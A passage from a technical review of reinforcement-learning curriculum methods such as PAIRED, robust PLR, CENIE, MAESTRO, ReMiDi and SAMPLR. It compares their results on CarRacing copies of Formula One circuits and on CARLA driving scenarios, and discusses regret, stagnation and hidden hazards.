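The circuits include Monza, Silverstone, Monaco and the Nürburgring. Jiang and colleagues left out the Japanese and Canadian Grand Prix because those tracks overlap themselves. None of the 20 layouts can be drawn with only 12 control points, so none can have appeared in training. The time limits are 1,500 to 2,500 time steps, compared with 1,000 for a training track. The camera view, the controls and the scoring rule stay the same.

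Each policy trained for 5 million steps, or 40 million simulator steps, because each action was repeated eight times. The policy then drove each circuit ten times without further training. Each method had ten training runs, so its average on each circuit covers 100 drives.

### The 2021 scores

The table shows average returns on five circuits and on the whole benchmark. DR means training on random tracks. AttentionAgent is an older CarRacing policy included as an outside comparison.

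| Circuit | PAIRED | REPAIRED | DR | PLR | Robust PLR | AttentionAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 67 | 415 | 458 | 561 | 712 | 580 |
| Monaco | −28 | 256 | 268 | 360 | 486 | 835 |
| Netherlands | 70 | 307 | 328 | 418 | 419 | 131 |
| USA | −119 | 120 | 263 | 243 | 381 | −192 |
| China | −101 | 7 | 115 | 84 | 228 | 344 |
| All 20 circuits | 19 | 293 | 341 | 408 | 534 | 477 |

The last row gives the overall means that Jiang and colleagues published. These differ slightly from the averages of their 20 individual results, such as the 26 for PAIRED and 531 for robust PLR in the earlier comparison with the repaired versions of PAIRED.

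Robust PLR beat DR on every circuit. It also beat the original PLR by 126 points overall. The original PLR did worse than DR on the American and Chinese circuits and almost exactly as well on the Belgian one.

DR was a stronger baseline here than in the mazes. Jiang and colleagues explain that the car earns points tile by tile, which makes learning easier, and that random tracks occasionally contain the difficulties of real circuits, such as hairpin bends and places where a second stretch of road appears in the image next to the one the car is on.

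REPAIRED beat DR only on the Russian circuit. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning is a poor way to train a track generator. A later result from Mediratta and colleagues weakens that explanation, because their modified version of PAIRED beat robust PLR while still training its generator by reinforcement learning.

### How much of a lap the cars completed

A fast lap earns nearly 1,000 points, and a lap finished just as time runs out earns 750 to 850, depending on the circuit's time limit. Given the time limits that Jiang and colleagues list, robust PLR's average score on every circuit was below the score for the slowest complete lap. Some of its drives must therefore have ended early or run out of time, and its policies were far from completing laps reliably.

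The scoring rule also puts bounds on how far the cars got. If a car covers a fraction f of the track in T time steps, then

return = 1000f − 0.1T

The time limits average 1,950 steps, so the time penalty averages between 0 and 195 points. Robust PLR's mean score of 534 therefore implies that its cars covered 53% to 73% of the track on average. For DR, the range is 34% to 54%. On the Chinese circuit, robust PLR's cars covered at most 48%.

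Speed affects the score much less than distance does. Finishing 500 steps sooner is worth 50 points, the same as covering another 5% of the track. A high score is therefore evidence that a policy can stay on an unfamiliar road, but only weak evidence of racing skill. The copied circuits reproduce only the layouts in a simple top-down game, so they do not test how a policy would control a real racing car at its physical limits.

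### The worst drives and the worst circuits

To examine robustness, Jiang and colleagues also took the lowest return from each policy's ten drives on a circuit and averaged these minimums over the ten training runs. Robust PLR had higher minimum returns than the other methods on many circuits, including the difficult Russian and American ones. They interpret this as evidence that selecting from randomly generated tracks comes closer to a minimax-regret policy than PAIRED or REPAIRED does.

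A method's single worst drive is only loosely linked to minimax regret, because regret depends on the average return on a level. The average return on each method's worst circuit is a closer check. The best possible return differs little between circuits, so the circuit with the lowest average is also roughly the one with the highest regret. Robust PLR also comes first by this measure, with an average of 228 on its worst circuit, compared with 115 for DR, 84 for PLR, 7 for REPAIRED and −119 for PAIRED.

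The theoretical guarantee does not explain this result, because it covers only levels that the free parameters can describe, and the Formula One circuits are outside that range. The experiment is separate evidence that a policy trained on demanding 12-point tracks also performs better on other demanding tracks.

### A policy with far more training

AttentionAgent uses self-attention, which lets the policy concentrate on a few parts of the image. Its developers trained a population of 256 agents for 8.2 billion steps, about 200 times as many as a robust PLR policy received, even when each of that policy's decisions counts as eight steps. Repeating the training would have taken a great deal of compute, so Jiang and colleagues tested the single set of network weights that the developers had released.

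Robust PLR's overall average was 57 points higher than AttentionAgent's, but AttentionAgent did better on 10 of the 20 circuits. AttentionAgent's results also varied much more between circuits. It averaged 835 in Monaco, close to the 850 points for a complete lap that takes the full time limit, but −192 on the American circuit. Under the scoring rule, a score of −192 means it used almost the whole time limit and covered less than 1% of the track.

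There was only one training run, so it is unclear whether such failures are typical of the method. The two policies also differ in network design and training algorithm, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of choosing better tracks. The comparison between robust PLR and DR isolates that effect, because both train the same kind of policy with the same algorithm.

Later methods are still compared with AttentionAgent. In experiments by Azad and colleagues, CLUTR, which chooses tracks from a learned space, beat AttentionAgent on nine circuits, though their averages were close.

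### A minimax adversary without impossible tracks

The 2021 results for Formula One circuits do not include a minimax adversary. Teoh, Li and Varakantham added one in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*. They trained five policies per method for about 5.5 million steps and ran 50 trials on each circuit.

| Method | Average return on 20 circuits |
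|---|---|
| Minimax adversary | 99 |
| PAIRED | 105 |
| DR | 214 |
| Robust PLR | 392 |
| Novelty alone (CENIE) | 465 |
| DIPLR (regret and diversity) | 499 |
| Robust PLR with CENIE | 553 |

The absolute scores are not comparable with those from 2021. DR scored 127 points lower and robust PLR 142 lower, even though Teoh and colleagues built on the code of Jiang and colleagues and trained slightly longer. The listed time limits differ for three circuits, but that cannot fully explain the drop, because both methods scored lower on all 20. The gap between the two methods hardly changed, going from 193 points to 178. Comparing methods within one study therefore seems much safer than comparing scores between studies.

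The minimax adversary did much worse than robust PLR and also worse than DR. Impossible tracks are an unlikely cause, even though the result looks like the expected failure of minimax training. CarRacing has no other traffic, its tracks form closed loops, and the simulator limits how sharply they can bend, so a car that slows down enough should be able to get round all of them. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about unwinnable scenarios.

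Low return and high regret are also nearly equivalent in this game. A driver loses at most 100 points over the 1,000 time steps on a training track. If some driver can complete every track in time, the best possible return is always between 900 and 1,000. A policy that scores 300 points on one track and 450 on another then has a regret of at least 600 on the first and at most 550 on the second. A minimax adversary would therefore choose nearly the same tracks as a designer with access to the true regret.

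The difference between 99 and 392 must then come mainly from how the designers find and score tracks. PAIRED also builds its own tracks, and it did about as badly as the minimax adversary, although it is designed to maximize regret. Their results varied so much between runs that the 6-point difference between them is not meaningful.

A track can also be possible to drive but too hard for an inexperienced policy. The policy may leave the road at the first bend whatever actions it takes, which gives it little to learn from. The minimax adversary would keep choosing such tracks. Robust PLR may avoid them only because positive value loss is close to zero on tracks where the policy always fails in the same way.

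### Adding novelty to regret

Teoh and colleagues' method, CENIE, prioritizes tracks that put the car in unfamiliar situations. It records the policy's observation-action pairs from the last 32 training tracks. For CarRacing, a neural network first compresses each image into a smaller set of features.

CENIE then fits a Gaussian mixture to these pairs, which describes their distribution as a sum of 6 to 15 bell-shaped clusters. The mixture assigns a density p(x) to any pair x, which is high for familiar combinations and low for rare ones. If a drive on a track produces n pairs, the track's novelty is

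novelty = −(1/n) × (log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ))

A track's novelty is 2.3 if every pair on it has a density of 0.1, and 6.9 if every pair has a density of 0.001. Two tracks with very different control points can both have low novelty if they lead to the same kind of driving. Once the policy has practised hairpins on many recent tracks, another hairpin adds little novelty.

CENIE ranks the stored tracks once by novelty and once by positive value loss, and gives the two rankings equal weight in deciding what to replay. Adding novelty in this way raised robust PLR's average from 392 to 553. Most of the largest gains came on circuits where robust PLR had done badly:

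| Circuit | Robust PLR | Novelty alone | Robust PLR with CENIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monaco | 139 | 476 | 641 |
| USA | 155 | 363 | 416 |
| China | −23 | 281 | 278 |
| Russia | 644 | 550 | 594 |

Novelty alone averaged 73 points higher than positive value loss alone, but with five runs per method, that difference is only about one and a half times its standard error. Combining the two scores gave a much clearer improvement, at nearly four times its standard error.

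The combined method gave regret only half the weight, but the tracks it stored also had as much estimated regret as those stored by robust PLR, or slightly more. Teoh and colleagues explain that value predictions are less reliable in situations the policy rarely encounters. Positive value loss consists of prediction errors, so novel tracks can score highly on it even if their true regret is not especially large. The better driving shows that these tracks were useful for training, but they may not have had the highest regret.

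Teoh and colleagues warn that novelty can also favour unpredictable noise that the policy cannot learn from. An empty race track has little such noise, so this benchmark does not seriously test that weakness.

DIPLR, the second-best method in these experiments, also scores tracks on variety as well as regret. It compares the drives on each pair of stored tracks and favours tracks whose drives differ most from the rest. These comparisons take a lot of computation when there are many tracks, and they leave out what the policy has practised on tracks that are no longer stored. CENIE's average was 54 points higher, but with five runs this is weak evidence that its way of measuring variety is better.

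The repaired PAIRED of Mediratta and colleagues averages 641, which is higher than CENIE's average. However, it beat the robust PLR baseline in its study by 110 points, while CENIE beat the one in its own study by 161. It is unclear which method is better without an experiment that trains both under the same conditions.

### Rewarding the improvement itself

Regret measures how much a policy could gain on a level with ideal training. Li, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Marginal Benefit Driven RL Teacher for Unsupervised Environment Design*, propose measuring how much it gains from actual training instead. Their method, MBeDED, keeps two copies of the policy. Both start out the same, and one of them then trains on a newly generated level. The generator's reward is

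marginal benefit = return after training − return before training

If practice on a track raises the policy's return from 400 to 450, the generator's reward is 50. The older copy of the policy then receives the newer copy's weights. Unlike PAIRED, this method needs no separately trained antagonist.

The generator would earn nothing for a winnable level that is still too hard, or for an unwinnable level on which every drive had the same return. In a simulated lunar-landing task, Li and colleagues found that levels with higher regret tended to improve the policy more, but with much variation. A practical weakness of their measure is that a single round of training may change the return less than chance does from one drive to the next.

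MBeDED is also designed to keep its stored levels diverse. It represents each level by a few states from the drive, some whose values the value network predicted badly and others that resemble many other states. A new level enters the buffer if, judged by these states, it is less similar to the stored levels than the most redundant stored level is. Without this step, the generator tended to produce many similar levels.

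On race tracks, MBeDED did better than DR, PAIRED, REPAIRED and a minimax adversary. But Li and colleagues show its driving results only for the original CarRacing tracks and the Italian and German circuits. Jiang and colleagues had used the Italian and German circuits to choose their training settings, so those circuits are a weaker test of transfer than most of the other 18.

The comparison also leaves out PLR, which Li and colleagues explain by saying that methods based on random levels vary greatly between training runs. But in the 2021 results on the Formula One circuits, robust PLR had the smallest standard error of all the methods, at 7 points compared with 18 for REPAIRED. An earlier version of the work, *Marginal Benefit and Diversity Induced Unsupervised Environment Design* (Li, Li and Varakantham, 2023), did include PLR and reports better average performance for MBeDED on the same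 three kinds of track, over five training runs. That version still used positive value loss to decide which tracks to replay, so it does not show how well marginal benefit works as a replacement for regret.

### Racing against another car

A second car makes a level harder to define, because the same track can be easy against one opponent and difficult against another. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats the track and the opponent as a pair. In its racing game, the first car to reach one of a track's n tiles earns 1000/n points and the second earns 500/n. The cars can push and block each other.

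Choosing the track and the opponent separately can miss the most useful combination. In an example from Samvelyan and colleagues with four environments and three opponents, the environment and the opponent with the highest average regret have a regret of 0.4 when paired. Another pair has a regret of 0.6, although neither its environment nor its opponent stands out on average. They found the same pattern when they estimated a trained racing policy's regret on 16 random tracks.

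MAESTRO saves frozen copies of the policy during training and uses them as opponents. Each copy has its own buffer of tracks, scored by positive value loss. MAESTRO usually picks the opponent whose buffer contains the highest-scoring track, but every other opponent has a small chance of being picked. The policy then trains on that opponent's stored tracks, as in robust PLR. The opponents have to be frozen because a stored score would soon be out of date if the opponent kept learning.

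The researchers compared MAESTRO with six other methods. Three used random tracks and three used robust PLR, and the methods within each group chose opponents in different ways. After training, the policies raced each other on the Formula One copies. MAESTRO did best overall and spent less time off the road. The methods that used robust PLR also did better than those that used random tracks, which agrees with the 2021 result in a different game. Each method had only five training runs because each run took about 15 days.

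In another test, MAESTRO raced on three of the circuits against specialists that had trained only on the circuit being raced, for the same number of updates. MAESTRO beat them on average, although it had never driven those circuits. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute this to the variety of tracks and opponents in its training. These results measure success against particular rivals, not how MAESTRO would score when driving alone on the original benchmark.

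MAESTRO also has a minimax-regret guarantee at equilibrium, but only for zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The race is not quite zero-sum, because both cars can earn points by completing more of the track.

An experiment with MAESTRO offers a rough comparison between regret and difficulty as ways to choose opponents. Samvelyan and colleagues replaced regret with a rule from a rival method, which favours opponents that the policy rarely beats, much as a minimax adversary favours levels with low returns. The resulting policies were less robust and learned more slowly. The experiment used ten training runs, the number they used for a grid-based game of laser tag but not for racing, so it probably did not involve racing. The opponents were all earlier versions of the policy, so probably none was impossible to beat.

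## Hazards the driver cannot see

An empty race track hides little from the driver, but in traffic a parked van can hide a pedestrian. A policy's regret on a level is how much less return it gets than the best policy for that particular level. If the level includes the hidden pedestrian, the best policy slows down before the pedestrian is visible, in effect using information about what is behind the van. The learning policy lacks that information, so some of its regret may be impossible to remove.

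### A van that may hide a pedestrian

Two levels can look identical until the car passes a parked van, when a pedestrian steps out in one level and the road is clear in the other.

| | Road clear | Pedestrian behind the van |
|---|---|---|
| Return for driving fast | 10 | −100 |
| Return for driving slowly | 4 | 4 |
| Best possible return | 10 | 4 |

A policy that drives fast with probability p has a regret of 6(1 − p) on the clear road and 104p on the road with the pedestrian. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 6/110, or about 5.5%. Regret is then about 5.7 on both levels. More training cannot lower this maximum, because the policy sees the same thing on both levels until it is too late to change speed.

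This mix is an odd way to drive, because it hits about one in 18 of the pedestrians who step out and reduces the worst-case regret only from 6 to 5.7. If the policy had to keep to one speed, minimax regret would favour driving slowly, as Wald's maximin rule does whether or not mixing is allowed.

The van can also stall the rest of training. Suppose the policy earns 5 at a roundabout where it could earn 10. Its regret there is 5, and practice could remove all of it. A designer that uses the true regret still chooses the van, where regret is 5.7 and more training cannot reduce it. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. The minimax-regret rule does not help, because mastering the roundabout would leave the policy's worst-case regret at 5.7.

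With estimated regret, the outcome depends on which score is used. Suppose the policy settles on driving slowly. It then earns 4 every time, as the value network predicts, so positive value loss is zero and the van drops out of the curriculum. With MaxMC, a single fast drive on the clear road sets R_max at 10, and the score for that level stays at 6 from then on. The MNA score of Mead and colleagues detects moments when good prospects turned bad, so it would be high for the pedestrian level as long as the policy sometimes drives fast and sometimes passes safely.

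Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem on many earlier benchmarks, because one policy could often do well on every level and imperfect regret estimates reduced the effect. They expect the problem to grow as estimates improve and tasks become more complex.

### Refining minimax regret

Their remedy, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, replaces the single game between designer and policy with a series of games:

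1. The designer and the policy play the usual regret game until they reach an equilibrium.
2. The algorithm freezes the policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels the designer chose.
3. The two play again on the remaining levels, and the policy can change only what it does in other situations.
4. The process repeats until the designer has used every level.

In the example, the first game fixes how the driver passes the van, and the second addresses the roundabout. Beukman and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret over all levels stays at its minimum throughout. Each new game also lowers the highest regret on the remaining levels or leaves it unchanged.

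Minimising worst-case regret afresh in every situation can increase regret, as a counterexample from Beukman and colleagues shows. A player bets $100 on which of two levels it is in, after seeing a clue that is right 99% of the time. Following the clue earns $98 on average on either level, so the regret is only $2. If the player instead applies minimax regret after seeing the clue, the rule ignores how probable each level is. Because both levels are still possible, the player bets by coin toss, which has a regret of $100.

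The refinement does not improve how the policy drives past the van itself. The policy still drives fast there 5.5% of the time, because the first game had already determined that behaviour.

ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) is an approximate version that uses several level buffers. It runs robust PLR on the first buffer for a fixed number of updates, then opens the next one. Before storing a new level, it repeats the policy's actions on the levels in earlier buffers and compares the observations. If the whole run looks the same as on an earlier level, ReMiDi rejects the new level. If only part of it does, ReMiDi can store the level but trains the policy only on the part that looks different.

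### Experiments with hidden answers

Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to provoke stagnation, and scored levels by exact regret where they could compute it. In one experiment, half of the random levels were T-mazes, where the goal is out of sight at the end of the left or right arm. The correct arm earns 1 point and the wrong one loses 1, so a policy that guesses has a regret of 1 on both versions. Regret on an ordinary maze is at most 0.9, so Robust PLR ended up training almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on ordinary test mazes. ReMiDi moved on to ordinary mazes after its first buffer and solved more of the test mazes.

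A second experiment offered 64 levers, one of them correct. On some levels, the policy could see which lever was correct, and it scored 1 point for choosing that lever and −1 for any other. On the rest, the answer was hidden and the scores were 10 and −10. Random guessing has a regret of about 19.7 on the hidden levels, while regret on the visible levels never exceeds 2. Both methods found the hidden lever about once in 64 attempts, and no policy can do better. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi always chose correctly, but robust PLR had trained on so few of these levels that its policy was effectively random.

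The third experiment used four simulated robots. On some levels, the robot had to walk forward while the level distorted its movements. On others, it had to guess a hidden correct action, gaining 10,000 points if right and losing 10,000 if wrong. The table gives average returns over ten training runs for walking without distortion.

| Method | Ant | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
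| Robust PLR | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Minimax adversary | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Robust PLR and the minimax adversary both failed by training mostly on the guessing levels. Each guessing level can be won by a policy that happens to choose the correct action, but no policy can win reliably without seeing the answer. The designer favoured these levels because their regret was high.

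ReMiDi would be harder to use in traffic because it must detect when two drives look the same. A white van and a blue van produce different images, so an exact comparison would keep admitting the same dilemma. Beukman and colleagues suggest learning a model that estimates how likely a drive would have been on earlier levels.

*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* treats stagnation as one reason to score levels by learnability instead of regret. This would work for the hidden levers, where a success rate of 1/64 gives a learnability of only 0.015, but not for T-mazes, where guessing succeeds half the time and so gets the maximum score.

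### Learning the wrong odds

A designer that selects levels also changes how often hidden conditions occur in training. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a fraction q of all vans, driving fast averages 10 − 110q points, which beats the 4 points for driving slowly only when q is below 5.5%. Suppose the real figure is one van in 1,000, so driving fast averages 9.89 points. If the designer puts a pedestrian behind one van in ten, driving fast averages −1 in training, and the policy learns to drive slowly past every van.

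Anyone who thinks driving fast is reckless at the real odds of one pedestrian in 1,000 disagrees with the reward. Raising the penalty from 100 to 10,000 would make driving slowly the better choice at those odds. Changing the penalty makes that judgement explicit, whereas a curriculum changes the policy's caution as a side effect.

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis et al., 2022) calls this effect curriculum-induced covariate shift. The shift does harm only when the policy cannot infer the hidden condition from its observations. If ice is visible, the policy can learn to slow down on ice and speed up elsewhere, even if the designer chooses ice far too often.

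A theorem by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, limits how much a minimax-regret policy can lose in this way. The paper is mainly about policies that learn to pursue the wrong goal, but it also covers levels that the policy sees only in part. Compared with the best policy for the real odds, the minimax-regret policy loses at most

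g = (lowest achievable worst-case regret) − (lowest achievable average regret at the real odds)

For the van, the first term is 5.67. At one pedestrian in 1,000, always driving fast has an average regret of 0.10, the lowest possible, so g is 5.57. The mixed policy loses this full amount, averaging 4.32 points compared with 9.89 for always driving fast. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues. It would help at the roundabout but would not reduce the loss at the van, because it freezes the behaviour there.

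In practice, the odds may never settle. Once the policy drives slowly, only the clear road has any regret, so the designer stops choosing the pedestrian level. The policy then speeds up, regret on the pedestrian level jumps to 104, and the designer starts choosing it again.

Jiang and colleagues observed such swings in a game where an agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. The apple is correct on 70% of levels and earns 3 points, while the banana is correct on the rest and earns 10. Always eating the banana is best because it averages 3.0 points, against 2.1 for always eating the apple. Under robust PLR, the share of apple levels swung widely, and after 200 million training steps the policy did worse than one trained on random levels. When the designer controlled only the rooms and left the correct fruit to chance, the agent learned to choose the banana.

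### Practising on ice without expecting it

Naive grounding, which samples hidden conditions at their real odds, would also remove the irreducible regret in the van example. A level would then be a van with a one-in-1,000 chance of a pedestrian, and the policy could reach the best possible return, 9.89, by driving fast. However, the policy would get little practice with rare hazards.

Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR), the method Jiang and colleagues propose, lets the designer favour icy tracks but corrects what the policy learns from them. At every step of a replayed track, it does the following:

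1. It estimates how common ice is on this track from the real odds and the tiles the car has already crossed.
2. A second simulator copies the car's exact physical state and redraws the ice on the tiles ahead, using this estimate.
3. The policy acts in the second simulator and learns from the reward and next state there.

In the experiment, each track has its own ice rate, drawn from a Beta(1, 15) distribution with a mean of 6.25%. After n icy tiles and m dry ones, the expected rate for the tiles ahead is (1 + n)/(16 + n + m). If 10 of the first 20 tiles are icy, the expected rate is 31%. The policy can therefore learn to drive on tracks that turn out to be icy without expecting ice at the start of every drive.

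Jiang and colleagues added black ice to CarRacing. The ice does not appear in the camera image, and icy tiles have zero friction, so the car cannot accelerate or brake on them. They trained ten policies per method for 5 million steps and tested them on the Formula One copies. The table shows average returns.

| Ice on the test circuits | DR | Robust PLR | Robust PLR, naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
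| Same odds as the real distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% of tiles | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% of tiles | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

The scores are not comparable with those from 2021, which were lower for DR even without ice. In this experiment, SAMPLR did as well as naive grounding at the real odds of ice and much better at 40% ice. Fewer than one random track in 2,000 has an ice rate above 40%, so training without a curriculum for ice gives almost no practice in such conditions. The extra practice did not make SAMPLR's policy overcautious on ordinary tracks.

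Robust PLR came last in every row because it showed its policy less ice than random selection did, not because it taught too much caution. Jiang and colleagues suggest that ice-free tracks allow higher returns and therefore more regret. Favoring high-regret tracks should steer a designer away from unwinnable scenarios, but here it also deprived the policy of practice on ice. SAMPLR's results at 40% ice show that the policy could have learned to handle ice better. The experiment did not include a minimax adversary, so it cannot show whether a regret or a minimax objective handles ice better.

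SAMPLR needs a simulator that can return to an exact state and knowledge of the real-world odds. Beukman and colleagues point out that it also assumes the designer keeps choosing every kind of level that occurs in reality. A designer stuck on levels with irreducible regret violates this assumption, and correcting the odds on those levels does not restore the missing kinds.

### Friction, blocked views and other drivers' intentions

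Whether a road hazard causes these problems depends on what the policy can find out before it has to commit to an action. A driver can test the grip of a uniformly wet road by braking lightly, but this does not reveal a patch of black ice around the next bend. Near a parked van, slowing down and moving away from the kerb improves the view but takes some time. Jiang and colleagues note that uncertainty can also persist because removing it would require too many resources.

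Other drivers' intentions are often hidden in the same way. Two merges may look identical until the car behind brakes to make room or closes the gap. That car's speed may hint at which it will do, but sometimes too late. In simulators like that of Abouelazm and colleagues, the designer can control such conditions directly.

The real odds are also easier to find for some hazards than for others. Weather records show how often roads freeze, and recorded traffic shows how often drivers make room. But a recording made from a car does not show the pedestrians who stayed hidden behind a van, so their frequency would have to come from another source.

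*Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) deals with hidden factors that can make the best decisions in a training task differ from the best decisions in the target task. It gives a sufficient condition, based on a causal diagram, for the best decisions to carry over, and an algorithm that builds a curriculum from tasks that meet it. The developer has to supply qualitative knowledge of what causes what in the target task. For a merge, this would include which hidden factors affect both the behaviour of the car behind and the outcome.

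## Generating intersection and merging scenarios

The designer's parameters describe the road on a generated race track, but at an intersection they mostly describe the behaviour of other road users, including where each car is going, how fast its driver wants to go and whether that driver stops at a red light. A CarRacing driver can probably get round almost any track by slowing down, but at an intersection another car can hit a driver who has stopped. A designer that controls the other drivers can therefore create collisions that no policy could avoid. Researchers have tried regret-based designers at intersections, but apparently not yet on motorway merges.

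### A scenario generator for intersections

Brunnbauer and colleagues built MATS-Gym, a training framework for CARLA, and describe it as the first use of unsupervised environment design in autonomous driving. It takes its scenes from Scenic, a programming language for describing scenarios. A Scenic description can require that several cars meet at a four-way intersection while letting other details vary within given ranges. Each random draw from those ranges produces one level.

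The curriculum experiment left five things open:

- the learning car's route (straight on, left or right)
- the number of other vehicles
- the target speed of those vehicles
- whether they keep a safe distance
- whether they obey traffic lights

The last two can turn a routine crossing into one where another driver runs a red light. Whether the learning car can still avoid a collision depends on where both cars are at that moment. Brunnbauer and colleagues do not report how many of their generated scenes were solvable.

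Their algorithm is a variant of REPAIRED, which combines a learned generator with replay. Each round, it either generates a new scene or replays a stored one. In both cases, the policy drives the scene and PPO updates the policy. The algorithm then scores the drive with MaxMC, which uses the best return so far in place of an antagonist's return. If the scene was new, a black-box optimiser adjusts the generator by trying out settings and moving towards those that score well, using only the scores as feedback. The search is much smaller than PAIRED's on race tracks, where the generator had to place 12 control points.

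Training on the new scenes should do less harm here than in the original PLR, because the generator is also optimised for high regret, as in REPAIRED. It can still do harm early in training, before the optimiser has found good settings.

Brunnbauer and colleagues compared this method with PLR and domain randomization, using three training runs per method and 150,000 simulator steps per run. The generator moved towards easier scenes, with more straight crossings and fewer, more careful drivers, so the policy trained on them earned higher returns in training. On 12 held-out scenarios, all three methods did about equally well at first. Later in training, performance declined more with domain randomization than with the other two methods.

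The result is modest. The learned generator had no clear advantage over PLR on the held-out scenarios, and there was no minimax adversary for comparison. The runs were also short; a CarRacing run lasts 5 million decisions.

### Why the scenes became easier

Brunnbauer and colleagues see the shift towards easier scenes as a sign that the generator adapted to a beginner. Their calculation of MaxMC could also have contributed. The reward arrives continuously, but at every step they compare the best return for the whole drive with the return predicted for the rest of it. On race tracks, Jiang and colleagues used only the prediction at the start.

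Suppose the policy always earns 100 points on an empty straight crossing, at an even rate. Its predictions fall from 100 to 0 and average 50, so the score is 50 even though regret is zero. On a busy left turn, the policy earns 20 points but has once earned 40, as a better driver would. Its predictions average 10, so the score is 30. The optimiser would therefore choose the crossing, even though the policy has nothing left to learn there.

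In the replay buffer, the generator's scenes had higher average scores than PLR's and were concentrated on fewer combinations of route and traffic. The optimiser may have found the most useful scenes for training, or scenes that the formula scores too highly. Repeating the experiment with only the starting prediction would help distinguish these explanations.

### Winnable for which car?

In another experiment, Brunnbauer and colleagues trained four cars together at an intersection and varied how each policy controlled its car. Some policies steered and braked directly, some chose a nearby point to drive to, and others picked from a short list of commands that a built-in controller carried out. The controller kept the car in its lane and avoided most collisions, but the cars often blocked one another and failed to finish. Cars using the other two kinds of control crashed often at first but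 later completed more of their routes, because they could leave their lane to get around trouble.

Whether a scene is winnable can therefore depend on what the car can do. If the car can avoid a collision only by swerving across a lane marking, a policy that can swerve can learn from the scene. Regret is zero for a policy whose controller never leaves the lane, because it cannot avoid the collision.

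### Evolving busier intersections

Abouelazm and colleagues adapted ACCEL, which edits stored levels, to CARLA intersections without traffic lights, where drivers have to work out among themselves who goes first.

A graph represents each scene. Its nodes are points at regular intervals along the road, and each is empty or holds the learning car, another road user or an obstacle such as a parked car. Its edges show which points follow one another and which lie side by side. A random generator fills in the graph, starting with the road layout and the learning car's route. It then adds other road users and obstacles, and finally sets how each of those road users will drive.

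An editor makes smaller changes. It can move the learning car's destination, alter another road user's type or speed, or add or remove a road user or obstacle. In the experiments, it made two such changes at a time.

The algorithm spends about 80% of its rounds training the policy on stored scenes and then editing them. In the remaining rounds, it only scores new random scenes. The buffer has room for 1,000 scenes and starts half full of random ones. When choosing what to replay, the algorithm weights the score at 0.7 and staleness at 0.3, the reverse of the weights that Jiang and colleagues used in CarRacing.

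Abouelazm and colleagues score scenes by positive value loss, which they call learning potential. A new or edited scene enters the buffer only if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring scene there. This tends to keep out scenes the policy has mastered and scenes where it always crashes in the same way. The procedure doesn't check whether a scene is winnable, so the score's usual errors with lucky results and unsolved scenes remain.

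The policy drives from camera images. Abouelazm and colleagues tested it on intersections it had not seen, at three traffic densities. A density of 100% means the scene holds as many road users and obstacles as the simulator's settings allow. The table gives the share of successful drives.

| Traffic density | Fixed training scenes | Domain randomization | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 71% | 80% |
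| 75% | 31% | 55% | 68% |
| 100% | 16% | 35% | 56% |

The paper's reported gains of 9% and 21% over domain randomization, at the lowest and highest densities respectively, are in percentage points. At full density, the curriculum policy averaged 2.27 metres per second, compared with 1.95 for the policy trained on random scenes, so it did not get these gains by driving more cautiously.

It also learned with fewer updates. After 1 million updates, it succeeded in 58% of drives at 75% density and 50% at full density. Domain randomization reached only 55% and 35% after 2 million. This comparison leaves out the extra driving the curriculum needs to score scenes.

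The results fluctuated during training. At full density, the curriculum policy's result fell from 50% to 37% between 1 million and 1.25 million updates before recovering. That drop is larger than the policy's 9-point gain in light traffic, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain. However, the curriculum policy was ahead at every checkpoint, and by at least 13 points in heavy traffic.

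How much of the improvement came from the score is less clear. The number of road users and obstacles in the training scenes rose gradually and eventually exceeded the number in random scenes. The policy's lead over domain randomization also grew with traffic density, as one would expect if the policy had simply practised more in heavy traffic. The study did not test this explanation with a baseline trained on random but equally busy scenes. It also included no baseline with PAIRED, PLR or a minimax adversary.

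Even the best policy crashed in 44% of drives at full density. Abouelazm and colleagues generated the test scenes at random and do not report how many could be completed without a crash, so some of these crashes may have been unavoidable.

This curriculum moved towards busier scenes, while the MATS-Gym generator moved towards quieter ones. The two findings are compatible if MATS-Gym's short runs ended before the policy was ready for heavier traffic. The methods also use different scores, and positive value loss does not give a mastered scene a high score just because its return is high.

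### Other drivers that learn to help or hinder

A designer that sets only the starting conditions cannot control how other drivers react once the scene is under way. In *Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Ratz and colleagues (2025) therefore train a neural network, the teacher, to drive all the other cars. The teacher has information about the whole scene, while the learning car has only a camera, a laser scanner and measurements of its own motion.

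A setting λ between 1 and −1 tells the teacher how difficult to make the traffic. Each car that the teacher drives earns

reward = (1 − K) × w × (its own driving reward) + K × λ × (the learning car's driving reward)

Here w is 1 − |λ|, with a minimum of 0.1. K depends on the distance d between the two cars:

K = exp(−d² / (2 × 5²))

If distances are in metres, K is 0.61 at 5 metres and 0.14 at 10 metres, so the learning car's performance can substantially affect only nearby cars' rewards. Those rewards are higher when the learning car does well if λ = 1, and when it does badly if λ = −1. At λ = 0, each car's reward depends only on its own driving.

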